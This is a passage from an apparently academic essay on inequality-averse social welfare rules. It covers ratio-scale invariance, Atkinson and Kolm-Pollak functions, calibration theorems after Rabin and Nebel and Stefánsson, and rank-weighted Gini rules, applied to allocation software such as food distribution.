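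### Testing ratio-scale invariance

Ratio-scale invariance is much harder to accept than strong Pareto or anonymity. The usual argument for it is that the unit of welfare is arbitrary, so if we can measure welfare in years or months of good life, the ranking shouldn't depend on which we choose.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that this conflates two things that doubling every number could mean. We could have halved the unit, leaving everyone's life unchanged, or everyone's life could have become twice as good. Sen had noticed the ambiguity in 1977. Only the first is a change of notation, and a rule can accommodate it without being ratio-scale invariant. Suppose f(w) = −e^(−0.1w), with w in years. A programmer who switches to months only has to divide 0.1 by 12, and every actual life keeps its place in the ranking.

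The axiom forbids this adjustment, so it makes a moral claim about real changes in welfare. It implies that if a loss of 0.9 to one person just balances a gain of 1 to another when both start at 50, then a loss of 9 must balance a gain of 10 when both start at 500. That might be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that units are arbitrary. Nebel grants that a theory satisfying the axiom is preferable, other things being equal, but thinks we can reasonably reject the axiom.

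The axiom also gives zero a special role, because multiplication leaves zero where it is and moves every other level. In machine learning there are often two natural zeros. Cousins applies the axioms directly to losses such as error rates, calling the result "malfare", and obtains power means with p of 1 or more, which a designer then minimizes. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 1% of cases in one group and 9% in another, and a rival makes errors on 6% in both. With p = 2, the sums of the squared error rates are 82 and 72, so the second classifier is better. But a designer could equally well treat accuracy as welfare, with levels of 99 and 91 for the first classifier and 94 and 94 for the second. The product of the levels, which gives the ranking at γ = 1, is 9,009 for the first and 8,836 for the second, so the first is better. On accuracy, the second is better only if γ is above about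 12.3. Both calculations satisfy the scale axiom, but the first puts zero at no errors and the second puts it at errors on every case.

Negative welfare causes a more serious problem. Blackorby and colleagues give the power functions that extend to it as w^r at or above zero and −β|w|^r below it, where r and β are positive. Since r corresponds to 1 − γ, this excludes every γ of 1 or more, for which f would fall without limit as welfare approaches zero. The rest fail because they are not concave on both sides of zero. With r = 0.5 and β = 1, f is the square root of welfare above zero, which is concave, but it is convex below zero. The values of f sum to −4.47 for (−5, −5) and −4 for (−9, −1), so the unequal distribution ranks higher even though total welfare is the same. If r is above 1, f is concave for negative welfare but convex for positive welfare.

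Apart from the utilitarian sum, the only functions in this class that never favour the better off have r = 1 and β above 1, so their graphs are two straight lines that meet at zero. With β = 2, a unit of welfare counts double for people whose lives are worse than nothing, but the rule gives no priority to the worse off among people above zero or among people below it. It would still rank Parfit's two hells by their total agony, a verdict he thought prioritarians could avoid. Nebel, citing the philosopher Campbell Brown, concludes more generally that once welfare can be positive or negative, ratio-scale invariance rules out seemingly reasonable ways of giving priority to the worse off.

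### What one indifference reveals

A designer who accepts the Atkinson family anyway can find γ by answering one question. Suppose two people both have welfare w. If one gains g, how large a loss l to the other would make the outcome exactly as good as leaving both at w?

If the person answering adds up f, the answer means that 2f(w) = f(w − l) + f(w + g). For small stakes, we can approximate f near w by using its slope f' and the rate at which the slope changes, f'':

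f(w + g) ≈ f(w) + g·f'(w) + ½g²·f''(w)

f(w − l) ≈ f(w) − l·f'(w) + ½l²·f''(w)

Adding these and setting the total equal to 2f(w) leaves (g − l)·f'(w) + ½(g² + l²)·f''(w) ≈ 0, so

−f''(w)/f'(w) ≈ 2(g − l)/(g² + l²).

The left-hand side is the proportional rate at which the slope of f falls as welfare rises. If someone answers 0.9 when g is 1, the right-hand side is 0.2/1.81, or about 0.11, so near w a small gain matters about 11% less for each extra unit of welfare its recipient already has.

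For an Atkinson rule, the left-hand side equals γ/w, so γ is approximately 0.11w. If the question was about people at 50, the approximation gives 5.52 and the exact solution is 5.55. This solution is unique because the power mean of 49.1 and 51 falls steadily as γ rises, so it equals 50 at only one value of γ. If the question was about people at 10, the approximation gives 1.10 and the exact solution is 1.11. Moving the zero of the welfare scale down by 10 turns the people at 50 into people at 60, and the same answer about the same lives then gives a γ of about 6.7.

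We have to ask for a point of indifference. If someone prefers (50, 50) to (49.1, 51), we learn only that γ is above 5.55. It could be 6 or 600, and a supporter of leximin would have the same preference.

The estimate is fragile even when the point of indifference is exact. The table uses the same question at a level of 50, with a gain of 1. The last column shows how much more a small gain counts for one person than for another with twice as much welfare.

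| Loss that just balances a gain of 1 | γ | Extra weight at half the welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.4 times |
| 0.95 | 2.63 | 6.2 times |
| 0.90 | 5.55 | 47 times |
| 0.85 | 8.81 | about 450 times |
| 0.80 | 12.46 | about 5,600 times |

An answer of 0.9 could easily be rounded from 0.92 or 0.88, and hardly anyone has a firm view about hundredths of a unit of welfare. Yet near 0.9, each hundredth changes γ by about 0.6. The estimate depends on the difference between g and l, which is small, so even a modest error in l is large relative to that difference.

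Larger stakes make the estimate of γ less sensitive to errors in people's answers. Someone whose γ is exactly 2 would accept a loss of 12.5 at a level of 50 in return for a gain of 25. If they understated the loss by 10%, we would estimate their γ at 2.4. With a gain of 1, the same person would accept a loss of 0.96, and understating that by 10% would give an estimate of 7.8. However, people may find small stakes easier to judge.

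### The same answer at every level

Many people would say that the level people start at shouldn't matter. If losing 0.9 balances gaining 1 for two people at 50, they see no reason to answer differently for two people at 10 or at 100. But these answers imply a γ of 1.11 at 10, 5.55 at 50 and 11.10 at 100. No single γ fits all three, so this natural pattern of judgement contradicts every Atkinson rule.

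What stays constant in this pattern is −f''/f', at about 0.11. The functions for which it is constant and positive have the form

f(w) = −e^(−αw),

apart from changes of scale and origin that don't affect the ranking. Economists call this the Kolm-Pollak form, after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. For the answer of 0.9, the exact value of α is 0.111. (If we asked only about gains of exactly 1, f could still have small ripples that the answers would miss. Asking about smaller and smaller gains as well removes them.)

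The Kolm-Pollak form replaces ratio-scale invariance with the condition that adding the same amount to everyone's welfare never changes the ranking. It therefore needs no special zero and works just as well for lives below zero. However, α depends on the unit of welfare. An α of 0.111 per year of good life is 0.00925 per month, so a programmer who switched units without converting α would get a different policy. A designer who finds zero hard to define may prefer this form, while one who thinks tradeoffs should be proportional to people's welfare will prefer Atkinson's.

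The choice between the Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak rules can matter more than the answer used to set their parameters. Suppose a designer asks the question at a level of 50, gets the answer 0.9, and applies it to a food van choosing between (16, 1) and (5, 5). Both the Atkinson rule with γ = 5.55 and the Kolm-Pollak rule with α = 0.111 fit that answer. Under the Atkinson rule, (16, 1) is only as good as both neighbourhoods having 1.16, so the van crosses town to deliver (5, 5). Under the Kolm-Pollak rule, (16, 1) is as good as both having 5.68, so the food stays near the donor. The rules still disagree if the designer gets the same answer at a level of 10. The Atkinson γ drops to 1.11 and (16, 1) becomes as good as both having 3.60, which is still below 5, while the Kolm-Pollak result stays the same.

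### Doing without a formula

In principle, a designer could avoid this choice by asking more questions and letting the answers determine f. If we knew the point of indifference for very small stakes at every level of welfare, the approximation above would become exact and give −f''/f' everywhere. From that we could recover the slope of f up to a constant multiple, and then f itself up to its scale and origin, which don't affect the ranking. Someone whose tolerated losses stay the same in percentage terms would have an Atkinson function, someone whose tolerated losses stay the same in absolute terms would have a Kolm-Pollak function, and most people would presumably have neither.

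But nobody can answer infinitely many questions, and a finite number of answers gives only bounds on f. If we assume only that f is increasing and concave, the earlier judgement that (50, 50) and (49.1, 51) are equally good implies that f is on average 10% less steep between 50 and 51 than between 49.1 and 50. Concavity adds only that f is at least as steep below 49.1 as it is just above it, and no steeper above 51 than it is on average between 50 and 51.

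Now suppose one of the two people falls from 50 to 45. The table shows what level the other would have to reach to make up for the loss, under four functions that all fit the judgement exactly.

| Function | Level needed to balance a fall from 50 to 45 |
|---|---|
| Two straight lines meeting at 50, with the upper one 10% less steep | 55.6 |
| Atkinson, γ = 5.55 | 61.7 |
| Kolm-Pollak, α = 0.111 | 62.2 |
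| A concave function that levels off soon after 51 | no level is enough |

The first row is the lowest level that any concave function consistent with the judgement allows, and there is no highest level. These bounds show that (50, 50) is better than (45, 55), but not whether it is better than (45, 60) or even (45, 6,000). A second question may not help. If the person also says that a loss of 0.9 balances a gain of 1 for two people at 55, there is still no upper limit, and the lower limit stays at 55.6 because f could be straight from 50 to that level and bend just above it. Many such questions would tighten the bounds, sometimes by a lot, but only within the range of levels they covered and in the directions where concavity extends the answers.

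The Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak results in the table are close because 45 and 62 are not far from 50 and because both functions are smooth curves. The straight lines in the first row show how much smoothness contributes, even close to 50. The choice of formula still matters, since choosing one of these two functions over the other changes which neighbourhood gets the van when the levels are between 1 and 16.

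Most of what the fitted rule implies therefore comes from the formula rather than the judgement, and the formula is usually chosen before anyone is asked for a judgement. Pardeshi and colleagues, for example, restrict their search to weighted power means, justify the restriction by citing Cousins's axioms, and then show how to learn p and the weights from a policymaker's decisions. More decisions would improve the estimate of p, but the fitted rule would still be a power mean and not, say, a Kolm-Pollak function. The restriction is reasonable if the policymaker thinks in proportions. If not, the estimated p is only the closest fit in the wrong family, and it may be a poor guide to decisions about people much better or worse off than those in the data.

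Someone who wants to defend the Atkinson family therefore has to defend ratio-scale invariance as a moral view. Asking a second question at a level far from the first would at least show whether the person answering shares that view. Someone who answered 0.9 at a level of 50 should answer about 0.64 at a level of 10 if their rule is Atkinson's, or 0.9 again if it is Kolm-Pollak. An answer of 0.8 would fit neither rule, which a designer could not discover by asking only one question.

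## Calibration theorems: what small tradeoffs imply for large ones

A single judgement about two people at a level of 50 barely constrains f unless the designer also assumes a formula, but the same judgement made at every level constrains it much more. If someone would never accept a loss of 0.9 to one person for a gain of 1 to another, however well off the two were at the start, then concavity alone determines what they must conclude about some enormous tradeoffs. Calibration arguments like this began in the theory of risk.

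### Rabin's theorem

Expected utility theory assumes that people compare gambles by averaging the utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The theory can explain why someone turns down a favourable gamble only if utility is concave in wealth, meaning that an extra dollar adds less utility the wealthier a person is. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this explanation fails for modest stakes, because even a little caution over modest stakes implies absurd caution over large ones.

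Suppose that, at any level of wealth, Carol would turn down a fair coin toss that wins her $110 or loses her $100. Then her next $110 must add less utility than her last $100 did. Since her utility is concave, her last $100 added at most ten-elevenths as much as her last $110. So each successive $110 adds less than ten-elevenths as much utility as the $110 before it.

That small decline compounds. Once Carol is $4,950 richer, another $110 adds less than 1.4% of the utility it would add now. Any amount she could win would add less than 11 times as much utility as her last $100. The same compounding works in the other direction, so losing $880 would remove more than 12 times as much utility as losing that $100. She must therefore refuse to risk $880 on a fair coin toss even if heads pays a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that toss, though plenty of people would refuse the first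 one.

Critics have mostly disputed what the theorem shows about expected utility. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Exercise* (Schechter, 2006) summarises a reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who think the problem affects only utility defined over total wealth, not utility defined over income. If Carol evaluates what she might win or lose separately from what she already owns, her refusals at different levels of wealth no longer together imply a single, sharply curved utility function. Among the other responses listed in *Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2025), Ariel Rubinstein thought the paradox illustrated a problem with consequentialism, and several economists think the solution is reference dependence, meaning that people judge outcomes as changes from a starting point. But abandoning expected utility does not always avoid the problem. *Calibration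 Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to many of its rivals.

### From a coin to two people

In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) replaced the two outcomes of Rabin's coin toss with two people. They credit Tungodden and Vallentyne (2005), Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2009), and Pummer's 2013 dissertation with broadly similar results.

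In their example, Ann is at 49.1 and Bob is at 50. We can give Ann 0.9, which makes them equal at 50, or give Bob 1, which leaves them at 49.1 and 51. Nebel and Stefánsson think it reasonable to help Ann, because this sacrifices only a tenth of a unit of total welfare. They suggest, for concreteness, thinking of a unit as a year of very happy life, which makes the sacrifice about five weeks. Neither option makes anyone worse off than they are now, so a special dislike of losses can't explain the preference for helping Ann, although it might explain Carol's preference.

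The theorem applies to any rule that adds up f, as long as f increases and never gets steeper. This covers every Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak rule that gives priority to the worse off, along with functions that are curved below some sufficient level and straight above it. It also covers the utilitarian sum, but the conclusion about large tradeoffs doesn't follow there because a utilitarian never makes the small-stakes judgement that the theorem assumes.

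The proof is easiest to follow if we assume a stronger judgement, that we prefer (w, w) to (w − 0.5, w + 1) at every level w. Let D be f(100) − f(99.5), the amount that the half-unit just below 100 adds to the total.

1. We prefer (100, 100) to (99.5, 101), so the unit from 100 to 101 adds less than D.
2. We prefer (101, 101) to (100.5, 102), so the unit from 101 to 102 adds less than the half-unit from 100.5 to 101.
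3. Because f is concave, the half-unit from 100.5 to 101 adds at most half as much as the whole unit from 100 to 101. So the unit from 101 to 102 adds less than half as much as the unit before it.
4. The same reasoning works at 102, 103 and every later level, so each further unit adds less than half as much as the one before. The unit from 149 to 150 adds less than one part in 562,949,953,421,312 of what the unit from 100 to 101 adds.
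5. All the units above 100 together therefore add less than D × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which is 2D.
6. Concavity also means that the half-unit from 99 to 99.5 adds at least D. A fall from 100 to 99 therefore costs at least 2D.

So a loss of one unit outweighs any gain, however large. With welfare measured in years of happy life, if we should never take six months from one person to give another a year, then we should never take a year from one person to give another a million years.

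The argument also applies to more than two people. Because the rule is a sum, a verdict about one pair carries over to any number of identical pairs, so the rule would also forbid taking a unit from each person in half of a large population to give the other half any amount. Under the same judgement, one person's loss of 8 outweighs any gains to 99 others who start at the same level.

### Weaker judgements

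Half a unit of total welfare is a lot to give up to help the worse-off person. Nebel and Stefánsson repeat the calculation for weaker judgements, including one where only a hundredth of a unit is given up. In the table below, each column is for a loss that someone refuses to impose, at every level, for a gain of 1. Each row is for a larger loss, and each entry is the largest whole-number gain that the person must also refuse in exchange for that larger loss.

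| Larger loss | Refuses 0.99 | Refuses 0.95 | Refuses 0.9 | Refuses 0.75 | Refuses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | any gain |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | any gain | any gain |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 | any gain | any gain |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | any gain | any gain | any gain |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | any gain | any gain | any gain |
| 15 | 17 | any gain | any gain | any gain | any gain |
| 25 | 33 | any gain | any gain | any gain | any gain |
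| 50 | 105 | any gain | any gain | any gain | any gain |
| 75 | any gain | any gain | any gain | any gain | any gain |

Someone who makes the original judgement about Ann and Bob at every level can't allow anyone to lose 8 units, however much someone who started at the same level would gain. At 0.75 the limit is 4, and at 0.99 it is 75. Even 75 is hard to accept when the starting level w is very high, because a life at w − 75 can be as good as we like.

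A rough rule explains the pattern. If refusing a loss of 0.9 for a gain of 1 makes the weight on further welfare fall by about a tenth per unit, the weight halves about every 6.6 units, and a loss of that size outweighs any gain. The Kolm-Pollak function for which a loss of 0.9 and a gain of 1 exactly balance gives almost the same result. Its weight halves every 6.2 units, so no gain makes up for a loss of 6.2 or more.

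The table's units are arbitrary, so multiplying the small loss and gain by some number multiplies every other entry by the same number. If someone refuses, at every level, to take nine-tenths of a *day* of happy life from one person to give another a day, they must also refuse to take eight days from one person to give another any number of extra years. For a fixed ratio of loss to gain, the smaller the stakes at which someone refuses the tradeoff, the more extreme the conclusion.

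This happens because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. With γ = 2 and two people at 50, a gain of 1 to one person balances a loss of 0.96 to the other, but a gain of 0.01 balances a loss of 0.009996. A prioritarian who uses this function therefore makes small tradeoffs almost exactly as a utilitarian would. Someone who would always give up a tenth of the possible benefit to help the slightly worse-off person, whether that benefit amounts to years or minutes, can't be ranking outcomes by the sum of any moderately curved f.

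### Judgements that stop at some level

Prioritarians can reply that they favour worse-off people because those people are badly off, and that among people whose lives are all splendid, they may see no reason to sacrifice any total welfare. So perhaps the small-stakes judgement is right only up to some level of welfare.

Nebel and Stefánsson consider someone who refuses a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1 only at levels up to 100. They calculate that this person must prefer everyone at 75 to half the population at 55 and the other half at 1.67 million. The function f may be a straight line above 100, but it is almost flat by then. Each unit between 75 and 100 adds less than three-quarters as much to f as the one before, so by level 100 a unit adds less than 1/1,300 of what the last three-quarters of a unit below 75 adds. A fall from 75 to 55 reduces f by over 1,250 times what that last three-quarters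 adds, so making up for it takes more than 1.6 million units above 100.

The weaker judgements now lead to less extreme results. Refusing a loss of 0.9 for a gain of 1 means preferring everyone at 75 to half at 67 and half at 155, and refusing a loss of 0.99 for a gain of 1 means refusing a loss of 25 for a gain of 33. Nebel and Stefánsson concede that some of these results may seem reasonable, but they can restore the extreme ones by widening the range of welfare levels or shrinking the stakes. With a wider range, someone who refuses a loss of 0.99 for a gain of 1 at every level up to 3,000 must judge everyone at 500 better than half at 400 and half at about 6 trillion. With smaller stakes, someone who refuses a loss of 0.099 for a gain of 0.1 at every level up to 100 must judge everyone at 75 better than half at 25 and half at 185,418.

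An anonymous referee suggested exempting people at the bottom instead, arguing that it is nearly as urgent to help someone very badly off as someone slightly worse off. This exemption makes little difference if the judgement holds from 10 to 110, because the whole pattern then moves up by 10.

The implications are less extreme if the judgement holds only over a much narrower range. If someone refuses to impose a loss of 0.9 on one person for a gain of 1 to another only when both are between 40 and 60, the theorem implies that everyone at 50 is better than half at 40 and half at 94, but it doesn't rule out larger gains justifying that loss. Many prioritarians would accept that. The extreme results therefore depend on people holding the judgement over a wide range of lives, and a designer who has asked about only one kind of case has no evidence that anyone holds it that widely.

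### One judgement on a ratio scale

This way out isn't available for the Atkinson family, because under ratio-scale invariance a single judgement about percentage changes at one welfare level applies at every level. Suppose that at a level of, say, 100, we refuse to make one person 0.5% worse off so that another can be 1% better off. Nebel and Stefánsson prove that any concave rule with ratio-scale invariance must then refuse to make half the population 2% worse off, even if everyone else could be better off by any factor. If we refuse a 0.9% loss for a 1% gain, the rule must refuse to make half the population 8% worse off, however large the gain to everyone else.

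The 2% example is less damaging than it looks. Within the Atkinson family, refusing to impose a 0.5% loss on one person for a 1% gain to another requires a γ above about 96, which gives someone 10% worse off than another person roughly 25,000 times as much weight. Refusing a 0.9% loss for the same gain requires a γ above about 11. Only the weakest judgement that Nebel and Stefánsson tabulate, refusing a 0.99% loss, allows a γ close to 1, and they agree that most of its implications are at least remotely plausible. They still find it uncomfortable for a prioritarian to accept only this judgement, because refusing a 0.95% loss seems no less reasonable.

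For the Atkinson rule there is a short route to the size of the loss that no gain can offset. When γ is above 1, f(w) is negative and rises towards zero as w grows, but never gets there. Start with two people at w. If one falls to a fraction k of that level and the other gains without limit, the total approaches f(kw) and stays below it. So no gain is enough if f(kw) is at or below 2f(w). Substituting the Atkinson formula turns this condition into k^(1−γ) ≥ 2, and the smallest loss that nothing can offset is therefore

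1 − 2^(−1/(γ−1)),

as a fraction of the starting level. With n other people who could all gain, n + 1 replaces the 2.

| γ | Gain that offsets a 10% loss | Smallest loss that no gain to one other person offsets | Smallest loss that no gains to 99 others offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.8% | 75% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 15.9% | 68.4% |
| 5.55 | 23.3% | 14.1% | 63.7% |
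| 10 | no gain is enough | 7.4% | 40.1% |

When γ is 1 or less, f has no upper bound, so a large enough gain to one person makes up for any loss that leaves the other person above zero.

The row for 5.55 is the Atkinson rule fitted to the answer of 0.9 at a level of 50. Under this rule, one person's fall from 50 to 43 is acceptable only if the other rises above about 130, and a fall to 42.9 is never acceptable. People could answer the original question without considering these larger tradeoffs. Under the rule fitted to the same answer at a level of 10, where γ is about 1.11, a large enough gain to the other person could make up for a loss of more than 99%.

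### Money and diminishing usefulness

Many utilitarians say they dislike unequal wealth because extra money is less useful to people who already have more. This makes utility a concave function of money. The theorem does not depend on what people are distributing, so it applies to this function as well as to prioritarian ones.

Nebel and Stefánsson consider a utilitarian who would rather two people had the same wealth than have one of them $500 poorer and the other $1,000 richer, at every level of wealth up to $100,000. If this preference is due only to diminishing marginal utility, the utilitarian must also prefer two people with $75,000 each to one with $67,000 and another with $17 trillion. Losing $8,000 would have to reduce the first person's welfare by more than becoming over 200 million times richer would increase the second person's.

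The example sets aside the enormous political and social damage such a fortune could do, so a utilitarian can't object to it on those grounds. A utilitarian could also say that money eventually stops improving people's lives, but it would have to stop not far above $75,000. Nebel and Stefánsson cite a 2010 study by Kahneman and Deaton, which found that people's evaluations of their lives kept rising with *annual income* to well over $120,000.

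Under a more ordinary utility function, the diminishing usefulness of money falls far short of justifying the small-stakes judgement. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, then taking $500 from one person to give $1,000 to another of equal wealth raises total utility whenever each starts with more than $1,000. If each starts with $75,000, a gain of $1,000 would justify a loss of up to about $987. A utilitarian who accepts this function should therefore approve of the trade at almost any level of wealth. Someone who still objects must have another reason, such as envy, resentment at unfair treatment, or a belief that people are entitled to what they have.

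Nebel and Stefánsson conclude that utilitarians should probably accept most such small trades, even though rejecting them seems reasonable. Accepting them doesn't commit utilitarians to maximising total wealth, because the usefulness of money may differ greatly between people whose wealth differs greatly. If software applies f directly to dollars or crates of food, however, the calibration problem arises whether the designer intends f to represent moral priority or diminishing usefulness.

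### Giving up the small judgement

The easiest response is to deny that we should help Ann. She is only about 2% worse off than Bob, and his benefit is 11% larger than hers. Even at γ = 2, each unit counts only 3.7% more for her, which is not enough to favour her. A prioritarian with γ = 2 therefore already denies that we should help Ann, and large losses of the kind in the table above become a problem for this view only when they reach half of someone's welfare.

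Nebel and Stefánsson think this gives up too much. If it were reasonable to give any priority to the worse off, they would have expected it to be reasonable to sacrifice a tenth of a unit for equality. If that sacrifice isn't reasonable, they would be inclined to bet on utilitarianism. But negligible priority across small gaps is weak evidence against priority across large ones. With γ = 2, a small benefit matters almost equally at 49.1 and at 50, but four times as much at 25 as at 50. Most of the cases that made people prioritarians, including Parfit's and Nagel's, involve gaps like the one between 25 and 50.

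There are also reasons to doubt the small judgement itself. Nebel and Stefánsson mention that it may be an overgeneralisation from real inequalities, which usually involve large differences in welfare. The exact equality of (50, 50) may well also affect our intuition about two friends with almost identical lives, even though a prioritarian should give no weight to equality in itself.

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) reports that 87% of survey participants were averse to societal inequality and 79% were averse to risk in their own lives. But the gambles in the survey involved moves between adjacent states of life satisfaction, so they are poor evidence about whether people would keep a judgement about a tenth of a unit at every level.

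### Accepting the large verdict

Other prioritarians could keep the small judgement and accept what follows. Nojoumian, in *Partial aggregation for prioritarians*, defends a version of this response. Partial aggregation means adding up people's gains and losses in some cases but not in all. Nojoumian objects to the view that a big enough benefit to someone already very well off can always outweigh a severe loss to someone badly off. Bounded prioritarianism avoids this by putting an upper limit on how much benefits can matter morally. All Kolm-Pollak functions have such a limit, and so do Atkinson functions with γ above 1. Nojoumian can therefore partly welcome the calibration theorem, because it shows that ordinary judgements about small stakes support a limit he favours for other reasons.

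Nebel and Stefánsson anticipated an appeal to boundedness. They doubt there is a good explanation for a limit, but their main objection is that the limit isn't what makes the verdicts extreme. Someone might sensibly refuse an infinite benefit to one person if it would ruin another, but refusing it is much harder to justify if the other person would be 2% worse off.

The Atkinson formula separates these two issues. At γ = 1.5, f is bounded, but a large enough gain to one other person can still compensate for any loss below 75%. At γ = 10, that threshold falls to 7.4%. Nojoumian's argument supports choosing some γ above 1, but it gives no reason to prefer 5.55 to 1.5, and only 5.55 fits the judgement about Ann and Bob at a level of 50.

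Nebel and Stefánsson also ask why anyone comfortable with such extreme verdicts would stop short of leximin. A prioritarian can answer that leximin rules out tradeoffs that prioritarianism still allows. Even at γ = 5.55, 99 people at 50 can gain enough to justify a 60% loss to another person at that level, and with a million beneficiaries the limit rises to about 95%. But prioritarianism's main appeal has been as a moderate alternative to leximin, and a rule under which no benefit to one other person can justify a loss of 7.1 to someone at 50 no longer seems very moderate.

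### Distrusting the numbers

Some readers will suspect that all these intuitions are unreliable, because numbers below 1 sound small and numbers above 100 sound large even though the unit of welfare is arbitrary. Nobody knows what a life at welfare level 1.67 million would be like, either.

Nebel and Stefánsson offer the ratio-scale version as an answer to the first worry. It uses only percentages, which depend on the scale's zero but not on its unit. They also argue that doubting our judgements about tradeoffs like these creates a problem for prioritarians, who follow Parfit in relying on judgement to set the degree of priority. If we can't trust those judgements, they see no way to justify any particular degree of priority, and a view that doesn't specify how much priority to give is of little practical interest. Their main claim holds even if some of the intuitions are mistaken, because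 it is that no rule of this type can satisfy all of them.

This answer works against someone who distrusts every judgement about welfare, but less well against someone who distrusts only judgements about tiny or astronomical amounts. We can imagine one life being 8 years shorter and another 80 years longer, and we may have firm views about whether the gain is worth the loss. A designer could set γ using questions of that size and accept whatever it implies for small tradeoffs. At γ = 2, this means accepting that Bob should get his extra year at a level of 50, which is a minor concession for avoiding absurd results elsewhere.

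The theorem can also help a designer who has no confidence in any one intuition. Every candidate for f implies verdicts at all scales, so the designer can see which combinations of verdicts are available. For example, before adopting a value fitted to small donations, the designer could calculate the loss that no benefit would offset and ask the people who gave the original judgements whether they accept it.

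### Changing the kind of rule

Nebel and Stefánsson are inclined to reject every strictly concave sum of f. They trust both the judgement about small tradeoffs and the judgement about large gains, and think that if utilitarianism is false, so is prioritarianism. They hope someone will find a better rule but are pessimistic, because other rules may have calibration problems too.

Following the replies to Rabin, a planner could adopt reference dependence and weigh each person's gains and losses from the current allocation, instead of ranking final levels of welfare. The small judgement at one starting point would then imply nothing about choices at another. But the value of a distribution would depend on where people happened to start. If a food programme's present allocation reflects years of dispatchers choosing whatever was convenient, it is a strange benchmark for deciding what counts as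 a loss.

Whitmeyer avoids Rabin's conclusion in a different way. Rabin assumed that Carol treats the coin as fair. If she can instead assign her own probabilities, she might turn down the bet of $110 against $100 because she thinks her chance of winning is below 47.6%, even if she isn't risk-averse. Whitmeyer proves that her refusal then commits her only to refusing bets that risk at least as large a loss and offer no better ratio of gain to loss. He also lets the utility of money depend on how the bet turns out, so that her other choices can't reveal what she believes.

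In a social welfare function, the weight on a person corresponds to a probability. Suppose f is a straight line, but Ann's welfare has a weight of 53% and Bob's has 47%. Taking 0.9 from Ann to give Bob 1 then lowers social welfare, even though f isn't concave. But taking 0.9 from Bob to give Ann 1 raises it, and anonymity forbids treating them differently. Anonymity therefore requires equal weights, so the weights can't be adjusted to rule out such a transfer.

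Giving Ann and Bob separate functions does not help either, if we make the same small judgement whichever of them would lose. Adding the two resulting inequalities shows that the average of their functions satisfies the judgement at every level. The calibration theorem then applies to the average, so the rule must refuse the extreme trade with at least one of them as the loser. Whitmeyer's escape therefore does not work for any additive rule that makes the same small-stakes judgement about everyone. It does work when the weights are unknown, as with the weighted power means that Pardeshi and colleagues fit to a policymaker's decisions. A policymaker who refuses to take food from one neighbourhood may only be giving that neighbourhood more weight.

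A rule can also let the weights vary without favouring any particular person. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a paper on triage and similar choices, describes a rule that compares a distribution with everyone having some level c. The distribution is better only if its weighted average exceeds c under every weighting in a certain set. The set can grow as c rises, so the rule can become more averse to inequality when people are better off. For two people who both start at c, refusing a loss of 0.9 to one for a gain of 1 to the other implies refusing a loss of 8 only for gains of up to about 8.9. This is the kind of moderate result Nebel and Stefánsson were hoping for, and it closely resembles Whitmeyer's because both depend on the ratio of gain to loss. But it covers only two people, and a population of thousands places much greater demands on the weights.

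## Whether other inequality-averse rules avoid the calibration problem

Nebel and Stefánsson suspect that additivity causes prioritarianism's calibration problem. Under an additive rule, each person's contribution to the total depends only on their own welfare, so all the rule's inequality aversion has to come from the curvature of f. A rule that also depends on how people's welfare compares has a second source of inequality aversion, so it might keep the judgement about Ann and Bob without ruling out enormous gains.

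### Rank weights for two people

The best-known rules are the generalized Gini rules, which weight people's welfare by rank. With two people, the worse off gets weight a and the better off gets weight b. Someone who prefers (w, w) to (w − 0.5, w + 1) must give half a unit at weight a more value than a whole unit at weight b, so a is more than twice b. If two people are equally well off, they must therefore refuse to take any amount L from one to give the other up to 2L. But if a is 2.5 times b, they will accept the trade once the gain exceeds 2.5L. A prioritarian who made the same judgement at every welfare level would have to refuse to take even one unit from one person, however much the other gained.

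A Gini rule for two people has a kink wherever their welfare is equal, because that is where they swap ranks and therefore weights. The rule can therefore reject the small trade at 50 and again at 500 without giving any less weight to welfare at 500. To reject the trade at every level, a function f has to bend at every level, and each bend further reduces the weight it gives to welfare above that point.

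One reason Nebel and Stefánsson looked at rank weights is that the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of choice under risk has the same structure, with the weight on a possible outcome depending on how it ranks among the others. Buchak has defended the generalized Gini family by analogy with her theory, which she argues escapes Rabin's theorem. Suppose Carol values each dollar equally but counts the worse side of a coin toss slightly more than 1.1 times as much as the better side. She turns down the toss that wins $110 or loses $100, but she would still risk $880 for a prize a little above $968.

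Rank weights also have a practical advantage. Adding the same amount to everyone's welfare or changing the unit never alters a Gini ranking of a fixed population. A designer therefore doesn't have to decide which life counts as having zero welfare, and negative welfare causes no difficulty.

### Rank weights for ten thousand people

The escape depends on the population being small. Suppose two members of a larger population are both at w, and we could move one to w − 0.9 and the other to w + 1. Nobody else is affected, and nobody else's welfare lies between the two new levels, so all the other ranks stay the same. If we refuse the trade, the better-off rank must have less than nine-tenths of the weight of the rank just below it.

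Suppose we make this judgement about every pair of neighbouring ranks in a group of six people. If the worst off has a weight of 1, the next five have weights below 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590. All six start at w, then three lose 2 units each and the other three gain G each. The losers now fill the three lowest ranks. At the limiting values, the losers' weights sum to 2.71 and the winners' to 1.98, so the trade is an improvement only if G is above about 2.74.

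That is a mild result, but each additional person adds a rank. Suppose we pair each loser with the winner half the population above them. In a group of six, the two are three ranks apart, so the loser counts at least 1/0.9³, or 1.37, times as much as the winner. In a population of 10,000, they are 5,000 ranks apart. If each person in the lower half would lose 2, the table shows how large a gain to each person in the upper half the rule must reject.

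| Population | Refuses a loss of 0.9 for a gain of 1 | Refuses a loss of 0.99 for a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 388 | 3.3 |
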